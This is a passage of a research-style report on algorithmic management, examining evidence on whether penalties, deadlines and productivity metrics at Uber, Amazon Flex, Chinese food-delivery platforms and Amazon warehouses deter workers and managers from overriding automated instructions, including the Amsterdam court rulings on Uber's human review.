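A third driver said that people sometimes skip toilet breaks because a few seconds can decide whether they catch a ride that counts towards a bonus. Losing $20 in bonus pay should weigh on that decision about as much as a $20 fine, even if the platform describes the bonus as a reward. Hsieh and colleagues were designing games and did not measure how often drivers skip breaks or obey warnings, so these accounts show how the pressure works but not its extent.

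### Drivers who deviate and keep working

Many drivers do override the app. Lindsey Cameron spent seven years on the research for *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), a qualitative study of how ride-hailing drivers respond to algorithmic management. She told Knowledge at Wharton that some drivers follow the app's rules and suggestions rigorously in the hope that this will pay off. Others try to game the system by turning the app on and off, moving to busier areas, or declining several rides in a row to try to push up prices. Cameron describes the choice drivers have in these interactions as small but "very real".

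Her findings are evidence against the claim that penalties leave drivers with no practical way to override the app. A driver who repeatedly declines rides either has an acceptance rate high enough to allow it or doesn't much mind losing their tier, and they keep working. Drivers can also choose when to work and where to wait, which many employees can't.

Most of these deviations, though, are attempts to earn more. The driver keeps the whole gain if the attempt succeeds, so she has good reason to risk a small penalty. She gains much less from avoiding a street that is dangerous mainly to cyclists. A penalty too small to stop refusals for profit could still deter a detour that mostly protects other people. A platform therefore could not conclude from frequent refusals that its drivers feel free to deviate for other people's safety.

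Cameron also argues that these small choices serve the company because they help keep drivers online. She wanted to explain why people willingly do work that has serious structural problems, and her account of drivers' tactics does not show how often they decided against a justified deviation from the app's instructions because they feared the consequences.

### Amazon Flex and partial replacement

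In *The Ghost of Middle Management*, Vertesi and Enriquez (2025) use the term "partial replacement" to explain why a platform would penalise a driver for using good judgement on its behalf. Middle managers coordinate and monitor routine work, and they also deal with unexpected problems. Platforms automated much of the coordination and monitoring, which software can reduce to times, locations and counts. Drivers now have to handle the unexpected problems, without pay or authority for doing so, while the software still evaluates them as if their job were simply to follow instructions.

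Vertesi and Enriquez give the example of a driver who goes around a washed-out bridge. The detour benefits the company because the customer gets the parcel, but the driver may be penalized for ignoring the app's instructions or missing the delivery deadline. If she obeys the app, she cannot deliver the parcel at all. A dispatcher who heard about the bridge would excuse the delay, but software that measures only position and time cannot distinguish this driver from one who got lost.

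One driver in workshops run by Hsieh and colleagues lost money by following the app's instructions rather than leaving them. He went to a city-centre pick-up point where he had nowhere legal to stop, so he waited in the bus lane. When a bus came he got a ticket, which he paid himself.

Vertesi and Enriquez contrast such drivers with managers in the flatter companies that spread in the 1990s. Those companies encouraged managers to bend rules when local circumstances called for it, and saw this as good judgement. Drivers improvise similarly but can be penalised for it. Vertesi and Enriquez think drivers cannot contest these penalties largely because the platforms left out the managers who would once have listened to them. They do not attribute the penalties mainly to a deliberate wish to punish initiative.

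They illustrate this with interviews that Enriquez held in 2019 with 40 drivers for Amazon Flex, Uber and Lyft. She recruited people on a New York street corner where day labourers gather, through a website for recipients of food benefits, and with advertisements in three languages. One driver spent four or five hours every morning trying to get a block of delivery work. Others took screenshots to record deliveries where they had no phone signal. A workaround like this lets a driver finish the job, but it takes time, and she has to think of it before anyone accuses her of missing a delivery.

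Vertesi and Enriquez state that the quotations illustrate their theory. They do not report how many of the 40 drivers had received a penalty for deviating, or how many had complied against their better judgement. Their argument makes the double bind plausible, and the interviews contain examples of the improvised work behind it, but neither shows how often drivers face it.

In an interview for Hendrix's *Algorithms and the Plight of the Gig Worker* (2021), Enriquez described a case close to the hazardous-road example. A stranger gave a driver a package and asked him to take it two hours away. The driver didn't know what was in it, but he believed that refusing would count against him and saw no way to report the problem. He made the trip and felt unsafe throughout. By Enriquez's account, he went to avoid a penalty, which makes the case stronger evidence of deterrence than a general complaint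 about the app. However, the account is second-hand, and she did not say what the penalty would have been.

The best-known account of penalties at Flex is Bloomberg's 2021 investigation, *Fired by Bot at Amazon*. Its reporter, Spencer Soper, interviewed former Amazon managers and 15 Flex drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly dismissed them. Amazon already used the four standings from Fantastic to At Risk, and drivers complained that obstacles outside their control, such as a locked gate at an apartment complex, lowered their standing. Drivers could appeal against dismissal, but those who lost had to pay $200 to take the dispute to arbitration. Amazon replied that people review the drivers its system flags.

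Even under the rules on driver standing in Amazon's 2024 guide, a driver who reaches a locked gate has no good option. If she waits for someone to open it, her later parcels may be late. If she takes the parcel back, the delivery is incomplete, and if she leaves it outside, it may disappear and lead to a complaint. Each choice puts her standing at risk, so a right to override the app's instructions would do little for her unless Amazon also excused the result.

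Amazon's reply matters because a reviewer who learned about the gate could excuse the delay. But she could not learn about the gate from the delivery times alone, so human review would help only if she read the driver's explanation and had time to consider it.

The arbitration fee also affected drivers unequally. For a driver who valued her account at $4,000, paying $200 made sense if her chance of winning exceeded 5%. For a driver who worked a few shifts a month and valued the account at $500, the chance had to exceed 40%. Many part-time drivers would therefore have had reason to drop good cases, so a low number of arbitrations would have been poor evidence that Amazon had dismissed the right people.

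### Whether most workers lose their jobs for disobeying

Enriquez made a much stronger claim in her 2023 article about the hazardous road. She wrote that, according to her research, most workers who lose their jobs under this kind of automated management lose them for disobeying "optimized" instructions. If that were true, fear of leaving the route would be entirely reasonable. She gave no figure and did not describe how she reached the conclusion.

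The research Enriquez had discussed with Hendrix two years earlier consisted of 41 short, structured interviews about how people worked with the app and what their job was like. She and Vertesi apparently used the same interviews, since they mention one Amazon warehouse worker in addition to the 40 drivers. To find out why most workers lose such jobs, Enriquez would have needed a sample of people who had lost them and the reason in each case. Her interviews with workers, most of whom still had their accounts, can show what they feared and what they had heard about others.

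Other sources give different causes for deactivation. *FareShare* (2025), a paper about a tool that helps labour organisers contest deactivations, lists safety complaints, problems with background checks and documents, and doubts about the account holder's identity or honesty as three common causes at Uber and Lyft. It does not list departing from the suggested route. Uber says people most often lose access because of expired documents and problems with background checks.

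Neither source refutes Enriquez outright. Uber has an interest in making deactivation sound routine, and its statement covers temporary suspensions, many of which end when the driver uploads a new document, so it is little help in explaining why people lose their accounts permanently. Uber may also classify a deviation as something else, recording a longer route as alleged fraud or an argument with a passenger about the route as a safety complaint. Flex drivers may also lose their accounts for different reasons than Uber drivers do.

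Even so, the claim about most workers lacks support, and the evidence for Uber and Lyft tends to contradict it. The interviews support a narrower conclusion, that drivers have heard of colleagues who lost their accounts after ignoring the app and some adjust their driving as a result. Such rumours can deter drivers whether or not they are accurate. A platform could easily weaken them by publishing how many accounts it closes each year because drivers left a route.

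### How often penalties deter a justified deviation

To estimate how often penalties stop drivers from deviating when they have good reason to, a researcher would need to know how many times drivers had such a reason, and in how many of those cases they complied because of a penalty. The interviews show that some drivers have complied for that reason, but they provide neither number. One clear case among the nine drivers whom Rao and colleagues interviewed doesn't justify estimating that penalties deter about a tenth of drivers. That estimate could be too high or too low, because drivers with grievances may be keener to talk, people who have lost their accounts are harder to find, and hardly anyone remembers a detour that had no consequences.

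Platform records would give a better sense of scale. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had used their legal right to obtain their data from Uber, typically more than 40 files each, and volunteered it for the study. The researchers examined pay and waiting times and reported no findings on overrides, but they showed that outsiders can study a platform's records without its cooperation.

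In trip records alone, a trip that a driver accepted out of fear for her acceptance rate looks the same as one she was glad to get. Researchers could partly get around this by comparing drivers whose rates are just above a threshold with similar drivers whose rates are well above it. If the first group refused fewer trips at the same hours and in the same places, the threshold would probably be the reason.

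Uber's changes in 2026 allow another comparison. The company lowered the requirements for Gold in much of the country but kept the original programme in New York City and three states. If refusals rose only where the requirements fell, the old requirements had probably deterred some refusals, although Uber changed the rewards at the same time. Researchers would then have to ask drivers why they refused, because refusing a poor fare lowers the acceptance rate by as much as refusing a threatening passenger.

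## Time pressure in food delivery and warehouse work

Deadlines can keep workers from using an override that the rules allow. A courier is allowed to stop and check an address, and a warehouse worker is allowed to fetch a ladder or report a blocked aisle, but the employer counts the time this takes as lateness or a slow pace. In the decision rule given earlier, each minute therefore counts twice, because it adds effort (t) and raises the chance of a penalty (p).

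The less time a courier has to spare, the more each minute matters. A courier running four minutes early can take a safer road that adds three minutes and still arrive on time. If she has only two minutes to spare, the same detour makes her late. If she is carrying three orders with that margin on each, it makes all three late.

An hourly target allows more flexibility, because a worker can make up lost time. With a target of 350 items an hour, she has just over ten seconds for each. If she spends two minutes fetching a ladder, she falls about 12 items behind, which she can make up within the hour by working about 3% faster. If she needs the ladder five times in that hour, she has to work 20% faster the rest of the time. Someone already working as fast as she can can't do that, so the time pressure is greatest for slower workers and those whose tasks most often require a pause.

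### Delivery deadlines and fines

*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2022) combined the work records of 100,000 couriers in Beijing from late 2021 with interviews with 15 couriers. The records came from either Meituan or Ele.me, which together held about 90% of the Chinese market. The platform's software assigned each order and set its deadline. Couriers often had 30 to 60 minutes to collect and deliver the food, usually by electric bike.

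Among these couriers, "crowdsourced" workers could turn down an order, but "specialised" workers, who worked minimum hours in a fixed area, could not. Specialised couriers could offer an order to colleagues several times a day, but if nobody took it within several minutes, it came back and they had to deliver it. Unless the platform also extended the deadline, a specialised courier who tried and failed to pass on an order had less time to ride safely than if she had never tried.

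At that time a bad review could bring a fine of 50 to 100 yuan, though some couriers appealed successfully. The chance to appeal is limited help to a courier deciding whether to stop. If she expects a fine of 100 yuan and thinks she has an even chance of getting it back, she still loses 50 yuan on average by stopping, and she has to spend time on the appeal.

Couriers in the study by Chen and colleagues described their relationship with the platform as organised but not controlled, and the software both helped them with their work and added new demands. The records include each courier's on-time rate, but that rate cannot show whether she was on time because her trips were easy or because she skipped checks.

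The deadline is a forecast. According to *When Data Becomes Judgment* (Meng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), platforms condense a calculation with many variables into a precise minute and a countdown. Customers take that minute as a promise, and the courier has to meet it. If a platform set the deadline at the time by which half of similar trips finish, half of its deliveries would be late even if every courier rode normally. If it used the time by which 95% finish, only one in twenty would be late. How often a courier has minutes to spare therefore depends on which forecast the platform chooses, even if the fine stays the same.

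A courier can also lose money when a customer complains about a late order. Meng and colleagues cite earlier research on Chinese platforms that, after a customer complained, held the courier at fault by default and imposed a financial penalty. One customer they interviewed wanted a clear record of how many minutes past the estimate counted as a punishable delay. Without one, customers judge lateness for themselves, and a courier can't be sure how late she can be without risking a penalty.

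### Riding for the customer's map

Meng and colleagues interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers of food delivery platforms in China about the live map, estimated arrival time and status updates that customers see. They asked customers open questions, such as when an order had seemed not quite right, without suggesting that location or time was the problem.

Customers often took the tracking map as a record of the courier's effort. One who saw a dot that was not moving assumed that the courier was stalling or busy with another order. Another had criticised a courier who was in fact riding through an area with a poor signal. Customers also suspected cheating when a courier left the shortest route, although couriers said they were usually avoiding a traffic jam or another obstacle. One courier admitted that some colleagues do take on too many orders at once, so the suspicion is sometimes right.

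Couriers know how customers interpret the map, and some change how they ride because of it. One keeps necessary pauses as short as possible so that customers don't get suspicious. Another cared only about speed at first, but later learned to look as if he or she was always moving forward. A third sometimes delivers a more distant order first because that order's status is more likely to alarm the customer.

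The clearest case of a deterred override is a courier who knows faster shortcuts but often keeps to the app's route. The shortcuts pass through places without a signal, where the courier would disappear from the customer's map. The courier could still take them, but stays on the route because of how disappearing would look to the customer. The deadline cannot be the reason, since the shortcuts would save time.

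Couriers may avoid a safer road because the detour takes longer and because the customer can see it on a map. A longer deadline would ease the time pressure, but customers could still see the detour and complain. Even if a platform stopped fining couriers for lateness, they would have reason to keep moving as long as complaints could reduce their pay or work.

Customers and couriers both wanted the platform to show the reasons for delays. Customers asked to see whether a courier was waiting for food or stuck in traffic. One courier suggested automatically recording when couriers arrive at and leave a restaurant, so they would not have to keep explaining. This would save couriers time and protect them from unfair complaints. It would help less if a courier chose a slower road because the usual one looked dangerous, since the only evidence of the danger would be her own account.

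These interviews are good evidence that the pressure exists, but they do not reliably show how common it is, because the researchers recruited couriers through social media and do not report how many of the 17 had given up a better route or a needed pause. Some couriers did not change their behaviour. The researchers also did not measure accidents, speeding or refusals, so the study cannot show whether couriers would ride more safely if a platform reduced its fines. Meng and colleagues add that couriers may be less watchful on platforms that treat complaints more leniently.

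### Hourly rates and recorded idle time

An Amazon warehouse worker's scanner gives supervisors a more detailed record of her work than a customer gets by following a courier on a map. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), describes "takt time", a measure of how long a worker takes over each task, in addition to the rate and recorded idle time.

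Workers at warehouses with robots told the committee that Amazon expected up to 350 items an hour from people who put goods into storage and up to 450 from people who take them out. On one machine that seals small packages, the figure was 600 an hour, or one every six seconds, which comes to 5,400 over a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. Amazon denies that it has "fixed quotas", and in a 2020 letter to members of Congress it wrote of "target performance expectations". The targets vary between sites, jobs and seasons. But workers said that Amazon disciplined people who missed them, which matters more to someone deciding whether to stop than what the company calls the target.

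Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, report similar figures from workers' online discussions, where people described a standard of just over 200 items an hour for new pickers and 420 at the busiest times of year. One worker told them that even 99.6% of the rate was unsatisfactory unless the manager accepted an excuse. If the manager judged the rate over nine working hours, a worker who otherwise exactly met her target would fall to 99.6% by stopping for two minutes.

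The French case over Amazon's scanners shows how detailed the records can be. In 2023, the CNIL objected to two indicators besides the idle-time one described earlier. The "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an item that a worker scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last one. The "latency" indicator recorded interruptions of under ten minutes and, according to PPC Land, covered the periods just before and after scheduled breaks.

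The Conseil d'État, the court that later cut the fine, found all three indicators lawful. It reasoned that the first was meant to catch storage errors and did not force anyone to work at a particular speed, that ten minutes was a substantial period of inactivity, and that the third covered only limited times of day. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, adds that the court weighed Amazon's interests against workers' privacy, health and safety. The court objected to the 31-day storage period because Amazon had not shown that it needed every indicator for that long. Amazon had already said it would switch off the warning for fast scans, SecurityWeek reported.

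The court was deciding whether the monitoring was excessive under data protection law, so its ruling does not show whether workers feel able to stop. The idle-time indicator's ten-minute threshold does allow many useful pauses, such as nine minutes spent dealing with a damaged shelf. But Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports that supervisors could also see how many items a worker had scanned in the last hour. At 200 items an hour, a nine-minute pause would lower that count by 30.

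How long the employer keeps the data also affects how much a pause can hurt a worker. If a supervisor can look back over 31 days, one bad hour may count against her weeks later, when she may no longer remember what happened. The CNIL thought real-time data and selected totals, such as weekly ones, would be enough to manage the work. Weekly totals would still include her lost items, but they would not single out the nine minutes in which she lost them.

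### When the record does not match the work

Cheon and Erickson's study describes what happens after a scanner records a worker as idle. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers, at times for at least twenty hours a week, and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 US states. None of the interviewees was a manager, and the researchers had no direct access to the warehouses. The study therefore details how workers understand the system, but it may be wrong about some of Amazon's rules.

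Amazon tracks "direct" tasks, such as picking and packing, through scanners, but it cannot track "indirect" tasks, such as restocking stations or training colleagues, in the same way. One worker who trains others has to enter a code to explain why she seems to be doing nothing. The record can also be wrong about direct tasks. Scanners log people out without warning, and a broken conveyor belt leaves packers with nothing to pack. The rate may also count a popcorn machine and a chocolate bar as one item each.

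A person then has to sort out the discrepancy. Workers said a gap of three to five minutes could lead a manager to ask for an explanation, which one of them called "bridging dead time". The manager can clear the record if she accepts the explanation, or give a verbal warning and take the matter further if she doesn't. One interviewee believed that more than two hours of unexplained time meant instant dismissal.

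Workers' explanations did not always persuade managers. When the system recorded one woman as having been on break for an hour while she was working, her managers believed her, which she attributed to her good relationship with them. She thought others might have had trouble. Another worker said managers sometimes blamed him for gaps that were not his fault.

A worker deciding whether to stop and report a hazard therefore has to consider both the lost minutes and whether her manager will believe her. The manager's reaction is hard for a new worker to predict, because she hardly knows the manager and may not know what the system records, which some interviewees had to work out for themselves. An entry code for safety stops, like the one for training, could reduce this uncertainty, but only if managers did not question everyone who used it.

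One worker, who was not a manager, alleged that managers edited people's hours in the system to hide figures that would make their own departments look unproductive. The allegation suggests that managers' own targets can influence which corrections they make.

### Overrides that raise the rate

Warehouse workers override the software, sometimes many times a day. Cheon and Erickson collected a long list of what workers call "tricks". A picker who gets a route with items far apart may log out for five minutes so that the system gives the route to someone else, then log in again hoping for a better one. Another picker printed barcodes for items and their locations so that she could scan them all in one place without walking to each shelf. A worker storing ten copies of a book scanned one copy and the shelf ten times, then put all ten away together.

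Like the ride-hailing drivers who decline rides to push up prices, these workers override the software when they gain from it. All three tricks raise the worker's rate, whereas taking longer to be careful does not. The first trick passes a bad route to a colleague. Two of the tricks weaken a check, because scanning each item at its shelf helps confirm that the right item is in the right place. The man with the books said his method worked as long as he had counted correctly.

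Workers also use tricks to take short pauses. Some open a menu on their screen when they go to the toilet so that the time does not count towards the gap since their last scan. One man asked a friend at the next station to store an item for him after two or three minutes so that the system would not mark him as off task. These workers could stop without being penalized, but they had to hide it. Such tricks would be of little use for reporting a hazard, because the worker has to tell a manager that work has stopped.

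Fear of discipline may not be the only reason workers keep up the pace. Cheon and Erickson draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where people made a game of beating their quotas. Winning was satisfying and made dull work bearable, and it also raised the company's output. Cheon and Erickson see something similar at Amazon, where most of the tricks serve management's interest in high rates. If a worker skips the ladder because she wants to beat her own record, a milder penalty might not persuade her to use it.

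### Pace, injury and skipped safety steps

The Senate committee's staff went further and argued that Amazon's rates make its safety procedures "nearly impossible to follow". Workers told the staff they regularly skipped steps such as using a ladder properly or asking a teammate to help lift a heavy item, because otherwise they would fall behind and risk discipline. This is direct evidence about overrides, because a worker has to set aside the pace Amazon expects in order to follow the safety procedures.

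Stopping a machine can be just as difficult. One worker described the job as getting as many products through the conveyor system as possible and not stopping it for any reason. An interim report by the Senate HELP Committee described workers who were told to keep piling packages onto a belt that was already overloaded and injuring people. Those workers may have been responding to a direct order more than a metric, and they may have lacked the authority as well as the time to stop the belt.

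Nearly 500 workers gave the Senate committee their accounts, and its staff held 135 interviews. People who contact an investigation into workplace injuries are more likely than most to have had a bad experience. Bernie Sanders, who chaired the investigation, was also a prominent critic of Amazon. But Amazon supplied only 285 documents in eighteen months, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff, so the committee had few company records to check the workers' accounts against.

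The committee's report calculates that Amazon's warehouses recorded 31% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that their injury rate was nearly double that of all other warehouses combined in each of the previous seven years. Amazon replied that its facilities are not "uniquely dangerous" and pointed to its courier and express delivery operations, which recorded 6.3 injuries per 100 full-time workers against an industry average of 9.7. The committee's comparison covered only warehousing and storage, so it did not include those delivery operations.

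Amazon's warehouses may also differ from others in equipment, goods and shift length, so neither comparison isolates the effect of pace. Amazon's internal studies come closer to doing so. The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* reports that a 2021 study, Project Elderwand, estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury increased. If each item takes one such movement, someone picking 350 items an hour would reach that number after about five and a half hours.

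The committee found that Amazon declined to enforce the limit after testing how it would affect customers. Amazon tried the Elderwand team's proposal for more breaks in a small pilot, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Rejects Senate Report on Workplace Safety Standards*. Kelly Nantel, a company spokesperson, called the proposed solutions ineffective and said Amazon had made other ergonomic improvements.

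If Elderwand was right, the pace of work can injure someone who never considers overriding anything. She may follow every safety procedure and still hurt her back through repetition. The finding is a reason to lower the rate, but it doesn't show whether the rate stops her from using her own judgement.

In 2020 Amazon launched a study called Project Soteria to find out what caused injuries in its warehouses. During the pandemic the company had temporarily stopped disciplining workers for missing speed requirements and had given them more time off. The Soteria team found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked Amazon to keep them. Senior leaders refused, citing the effect on productivity and on-time delivery, and then told the team to look for ways to maximise productivity without increasing injuries. Two years later the team again found a link between speed and injury and proposed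 a slower pace, which Amazon also rejected.

Amazon disputes the research itself. Nantel told ABC News, in *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, that a second team had evaluated Soteria's methods and findings and judged them invalid. The Senate report says that this team attributed the injuries to workers' "frailty" instead. Amazon also says that a judge in Washington state considered the Soteria paper before ruling on claims about the company's pace of work. However, Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024) notes that regulators in the same state had found a similar link between speed and injury.

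When Amazon paused discipline, it lowered the penalty for working slowly while the warehouses kept running. If fear of discipline had been stopping workers from fetching ladders or asking for help, they should have done both more often during the pause, and injuries should have fallen. The Soteria team did find a lower injury risk. But injuries would also have fallen if workers had just moved more slowly, and the pandemic was changing much else about warehouse work. To tell these explanations apart, Amazon would have needed to compare how often workers used ladders or asked for help before and during the pause.

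The evidence that time pressure stops overrides is therefore much weaker than the evidence that a fast pace harms people. It comes mainly from first-hand accounts by a few of the 17 couriers in Meng and colleagues' study and by warehouse workers who told the Senate committee that they skipped safety steps to keep up. The accounts are believable and come from two very different kinds of work, but like the drivers' accounts, they do not show how often this happens.

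## Managers and reviewers who can reverse an automated decision

A manager who clears a gap from a packer's record, or a reviewer who restores a driver's account, overrides the software for someone else's benefit. Her own account and health are not at stake, and reviewing these cases is part of her job. She still has reasons to leave a decision alone: the case takes time she needs for other work, she usually has to explain why she reversed a decision but not why she upheld one, and she may get the blame if a driver she reinstates later cheats passengers.

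The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is draft guidance for organisations whose staff check algorithmic decisions. In one of its examples, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given him a 9 based on his cover letter. She starts to doubt herself because an impression is harder to defend than a number, even though the number may be no better founded. Requiring reviewers to justify every reversal therefore makes it hardest to act on judgements that are difficult to put into words, which are often the ones an employer wanted a person to make.

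In another example, an intermediary settles claims on behalf of insurers and instructs its assessors not to favour the policyholder too often. An assessor who correctly approves a claim could still breach that instruction. The regulator regards such financial interests as a possible obstacle to meaningful review. It has also warned that lack of time can affect the outcome, according to Privacy-Web's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*. The examples are invented, so they don't show how strong these pressures are in practice.

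### Amazon's automated warnings

In September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the US National Labor Relations Board, which was handling a dismissed worker's complaint. She said Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors", according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*. Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse, roughly 10% of the workforce there, for inefficiency in a little over a year.

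Lecher (2019) made the letter public in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*, an article for the technology site The Verge. Amazon told Lecher that supervisors could override the process. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, Amazon then said that the lawyer had been wrong about the system's power to make decisions, and that the company was correcting the record with the labour board.

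The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a system can issue warnings by default and still let a supervisor cancel them. The same letter described managers who went round each day asking about unexplained absences and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. Under that default, however, a busy supervisor who does nothing has in effect approved the warning. Amazon's replies gave no figure for how often supervisors stepped in, so nobody can compare the 300 dismissals with the number that supervisors prevented.

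By 2019, managers at JFK8, Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island in New York, were following the rules in Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), though the copy cited here appeared online several years later. TOT stands for "time off task", Amazon's name for recorded idle time. A tool added up each worker's gaps of five minutes or more. Every shift, the manager had to speak to the "top offender", the worker with the highest total, however well everyone had worked.

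The manager reviewed the gaps with the worker and could deduct time for "true barriers", such as a tracking fault. If at least 30 minutes remained, the worker received a first written warning. At one hour the worker received a final warning, and at two hours the worker was dismissed. The thresholds were lower for anyone who already had a warning from the past twelve months.

Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) describes a form from March 2019 that lists five gaps in a worker's activity. The manager excused a bathroom visit and an equipment problem that a colleague had confirmed, but not 15 minutes spent going to the wrong floor, ten minutes of talking to a colleague, or 11 minutes that the worker could not account for. Those three gaps came to 36 minutes, still enough for a written warning, so correcting the software twice did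 not change the result. If the manager had also excused the trip to the wrong floor, the total would have been 21 minutes and no warning would have followed.

The guidelines discouraged managers both from punishing workers and from excusing them. Amazon required managers to consult human resources staff before issuing any warning, which added a step. But if they excused the top offender, they might then have to question the worker with the next-highest total. The guidelines made this optional, while Vice describes it as a requirement. Taking a worker's word was also risky because Amazon sometimes checked explanations against surveillance footage, which in one case disproved the worker's account.

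Another JFK8 worker had 3 hours and 57 minutes of time off task in one day in 2019. The worker could justify 1 hour and 12 minutes, and Amazon fired the worker over the remaining 2 hours and 45 minutes. To save the job, the manager would have had to excuse another 46 minutes. A manager can easily excuse a five-minute fault that a colleague witnessed, but 46 unexplained minutes would have been much harder to defend to human resources. Perhaps it was right that they would be hard to defend, since the worker had given no reason for them.

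Vice also obtained a list of 18 people whom Amazon dismissed from JFK8 in the first eight weeks of 2020 for exceeding two hours of time off task in a day. The list omits workers whose managers excused enough time to keep them below the limit. Amazon has said that fewer than 1% of its dismissals in 2019 were for time off task or a low rate. That figure is also little help in estimating how often managers override the system, because it would be low if managers excused most people or if few people ever reached the thresholds.

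Total disciplinary notices give some idea of the volume. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes court papers in which a lawyer for Amazon said that a warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, issued more than 15,000 notices in one year. The warehouse had about 4,200 workers, so that is roughly 3.6 notices each. A warehouse in North Haven, Connecticut, issued about one per worker. Robbinsville's managers may have been less forgiving, but the sites may also have differed in their work or staff turnover. Many of the notices probably were not about idle time, since Amazon told Reuters that most of its critical feedback concerns attendance, though Reuters could not verify this.

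Workers facing medical problems and other crises lost their jobs after attendance software wrongly marked them as no-shows, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Week's *Amazon concedes its paid and unpaid leave system is 'deficient,' 'inadequate'*. *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (Kantor, Weise and Ashford, 2021), an earlier article in the same newspaper, describes staff scrambling to save workers after the system sent them job-abandonment notices. These staff were clearly willing to override the software, but it kept producing new cases by default, and anyone they did not reach in time could be dismissed.

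Amazon's *Update on our vision to be Earth’s best employer* says that the main purpose of the idle-time metric is to find problems with tools, and that identifying under-performing employees is secondary. If managers used it that way, they would respond to a gap in recorded activity by fixing equipment such as a scanner. But managers at the JFK8 warehouse had a template for write-ups, which began by telling the worker that her "time-on-task performance" had fallen below expectations and left a space for her explanation.

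Workers at JFK8 could appeal against some disciplinary actions to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of fellow workers. The panel has no departmental productivity figures to protect, so it may be more willing to disagree with the record. But Amazon allowed appeals only after 90 days of continuous employment and excluded temporary agency staff. This left new workers, who are least likely to know how to explain a gap in the record to a manager, with no one else to appeal to.

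### Managers whose knowledge the company needs

In an article for the Weizenbaum Journal, Wood argues that most algorithmic management outside ride-hailing still depends on human managers. A representative survey found that algorithmic management in Germany and Spain is most often used to schedule shifts, and scheduling tools usually need a manager's input. But this does not always give managers much influence. Wood cites a study of Amazon by Kendra Briken and Phil Taylor, who found that management there "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics".

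Local managers had more say in a German case. Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024), in *Between control and participation*, studied a logistics company with more than 10,000 employees, which they call LogisticsCorp. The company had begun using software that analyses manual work through sensors on workers' bodies and around the building. The software recognises movements such as walking, bending and lifting, and calculates walking distances, waiting times and bottlenecks. The researchers interviewed managers, engineers and data scientists, and spent two days watching staff install the system at one site.

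Central management wanted to use the results to improve how its sites worked, but process engineers could not decide what to measure until local managers and shift leaders had explained the work. One central manager said the sites then had to check whether the results were plausible and applicable. A local manager who objected that a recommendation would not work in her building was therefore doing what head office had asked. She also faced no countdown, since each round of measurement lasted two weeks and the software made no decision that would take effect if she did not respond.

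At LogisticsCorp, the works council, the elected body that represents employees in German companies, had ensured that the software would not be used against individuals. Under its agreement with management, workers could refuse to take part, the data stayed anonymous, and nobody took measurements during breaks. The software could have monitored workers in real time, but the agreement did not allow it. The system therefore issued no automated warnings, and managers never had to decide whether to cancel one.

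Pressure on local managers could still grow, because central management intended to use figures from its best sites as targets for the others. A manager who rejected a recommendation might then have to explain why her site was slower. Krzywdzinski and colleagues also conclude that the system centralised knowledge and weakened workers, some of whom called themselves "lab rats". The case shows how a company can make disagreement easy, but the researchers do not report how many recommendations local managers rejected.

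Works councils do not always achieve this much. In other studies that Wood reviews, they had little effect on algorithmic management where unions were weak. Wood also notes that researchers have rarely studied workplaces outside platforms and warehouses, so Amazon and LogisticsCorp may not be typical.

### What Uber's reviewers did

European law gives companies a reason to employ human reviewers even if those reviewers never change a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing access to paid work can meet that standard. A company can avoid this restriction by involving a person in the decision.

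Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, quoted by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must consider all the relevant data, which may include information the algorithm never processed. The law also allows some fully automated decisions, such as those necessary for a contract, but the person affected can then ask for human intervention afterwards. Article 22 therefore affects both manager overrides and later reviews.

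In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these rules in three linked judgments on cases brought by drivers. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* summarises the case about dismissals, in which Uber had deactivated drivers for alleged fraud without any personal contact. The drivers asked for an explanation, but their right to information about the logic of the decision depended on whether it had been fully automated. The court therefore had to decide how much Uber's reviewers had contributed.

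BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* sets out the two-stage process that Uber described. Software first flagged signs of possible fraud, and two members of a risk team in Kraków then assessed the case under internal protocols. The lower court had accepted this process as described, but a second reviewer helps only if she forms her own view. If both reviewers follow the same protocol and look at the same data, they are likely to make the same mistake, and neither will learn why a driver took a longer route unless someone asks him.

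The appeal court found that Uber's reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. Uber had given no examples or numbers of cases in which its staff had contacted a driver. The decision was about what Uber could prove. The court did not find that every reviewer had approved every case without thinking, nor did it examine whether reviewers had quotas or faced consequences for disagreeing. Reviewers with no targets would have failed the same test if they had only confirmed what the software found.

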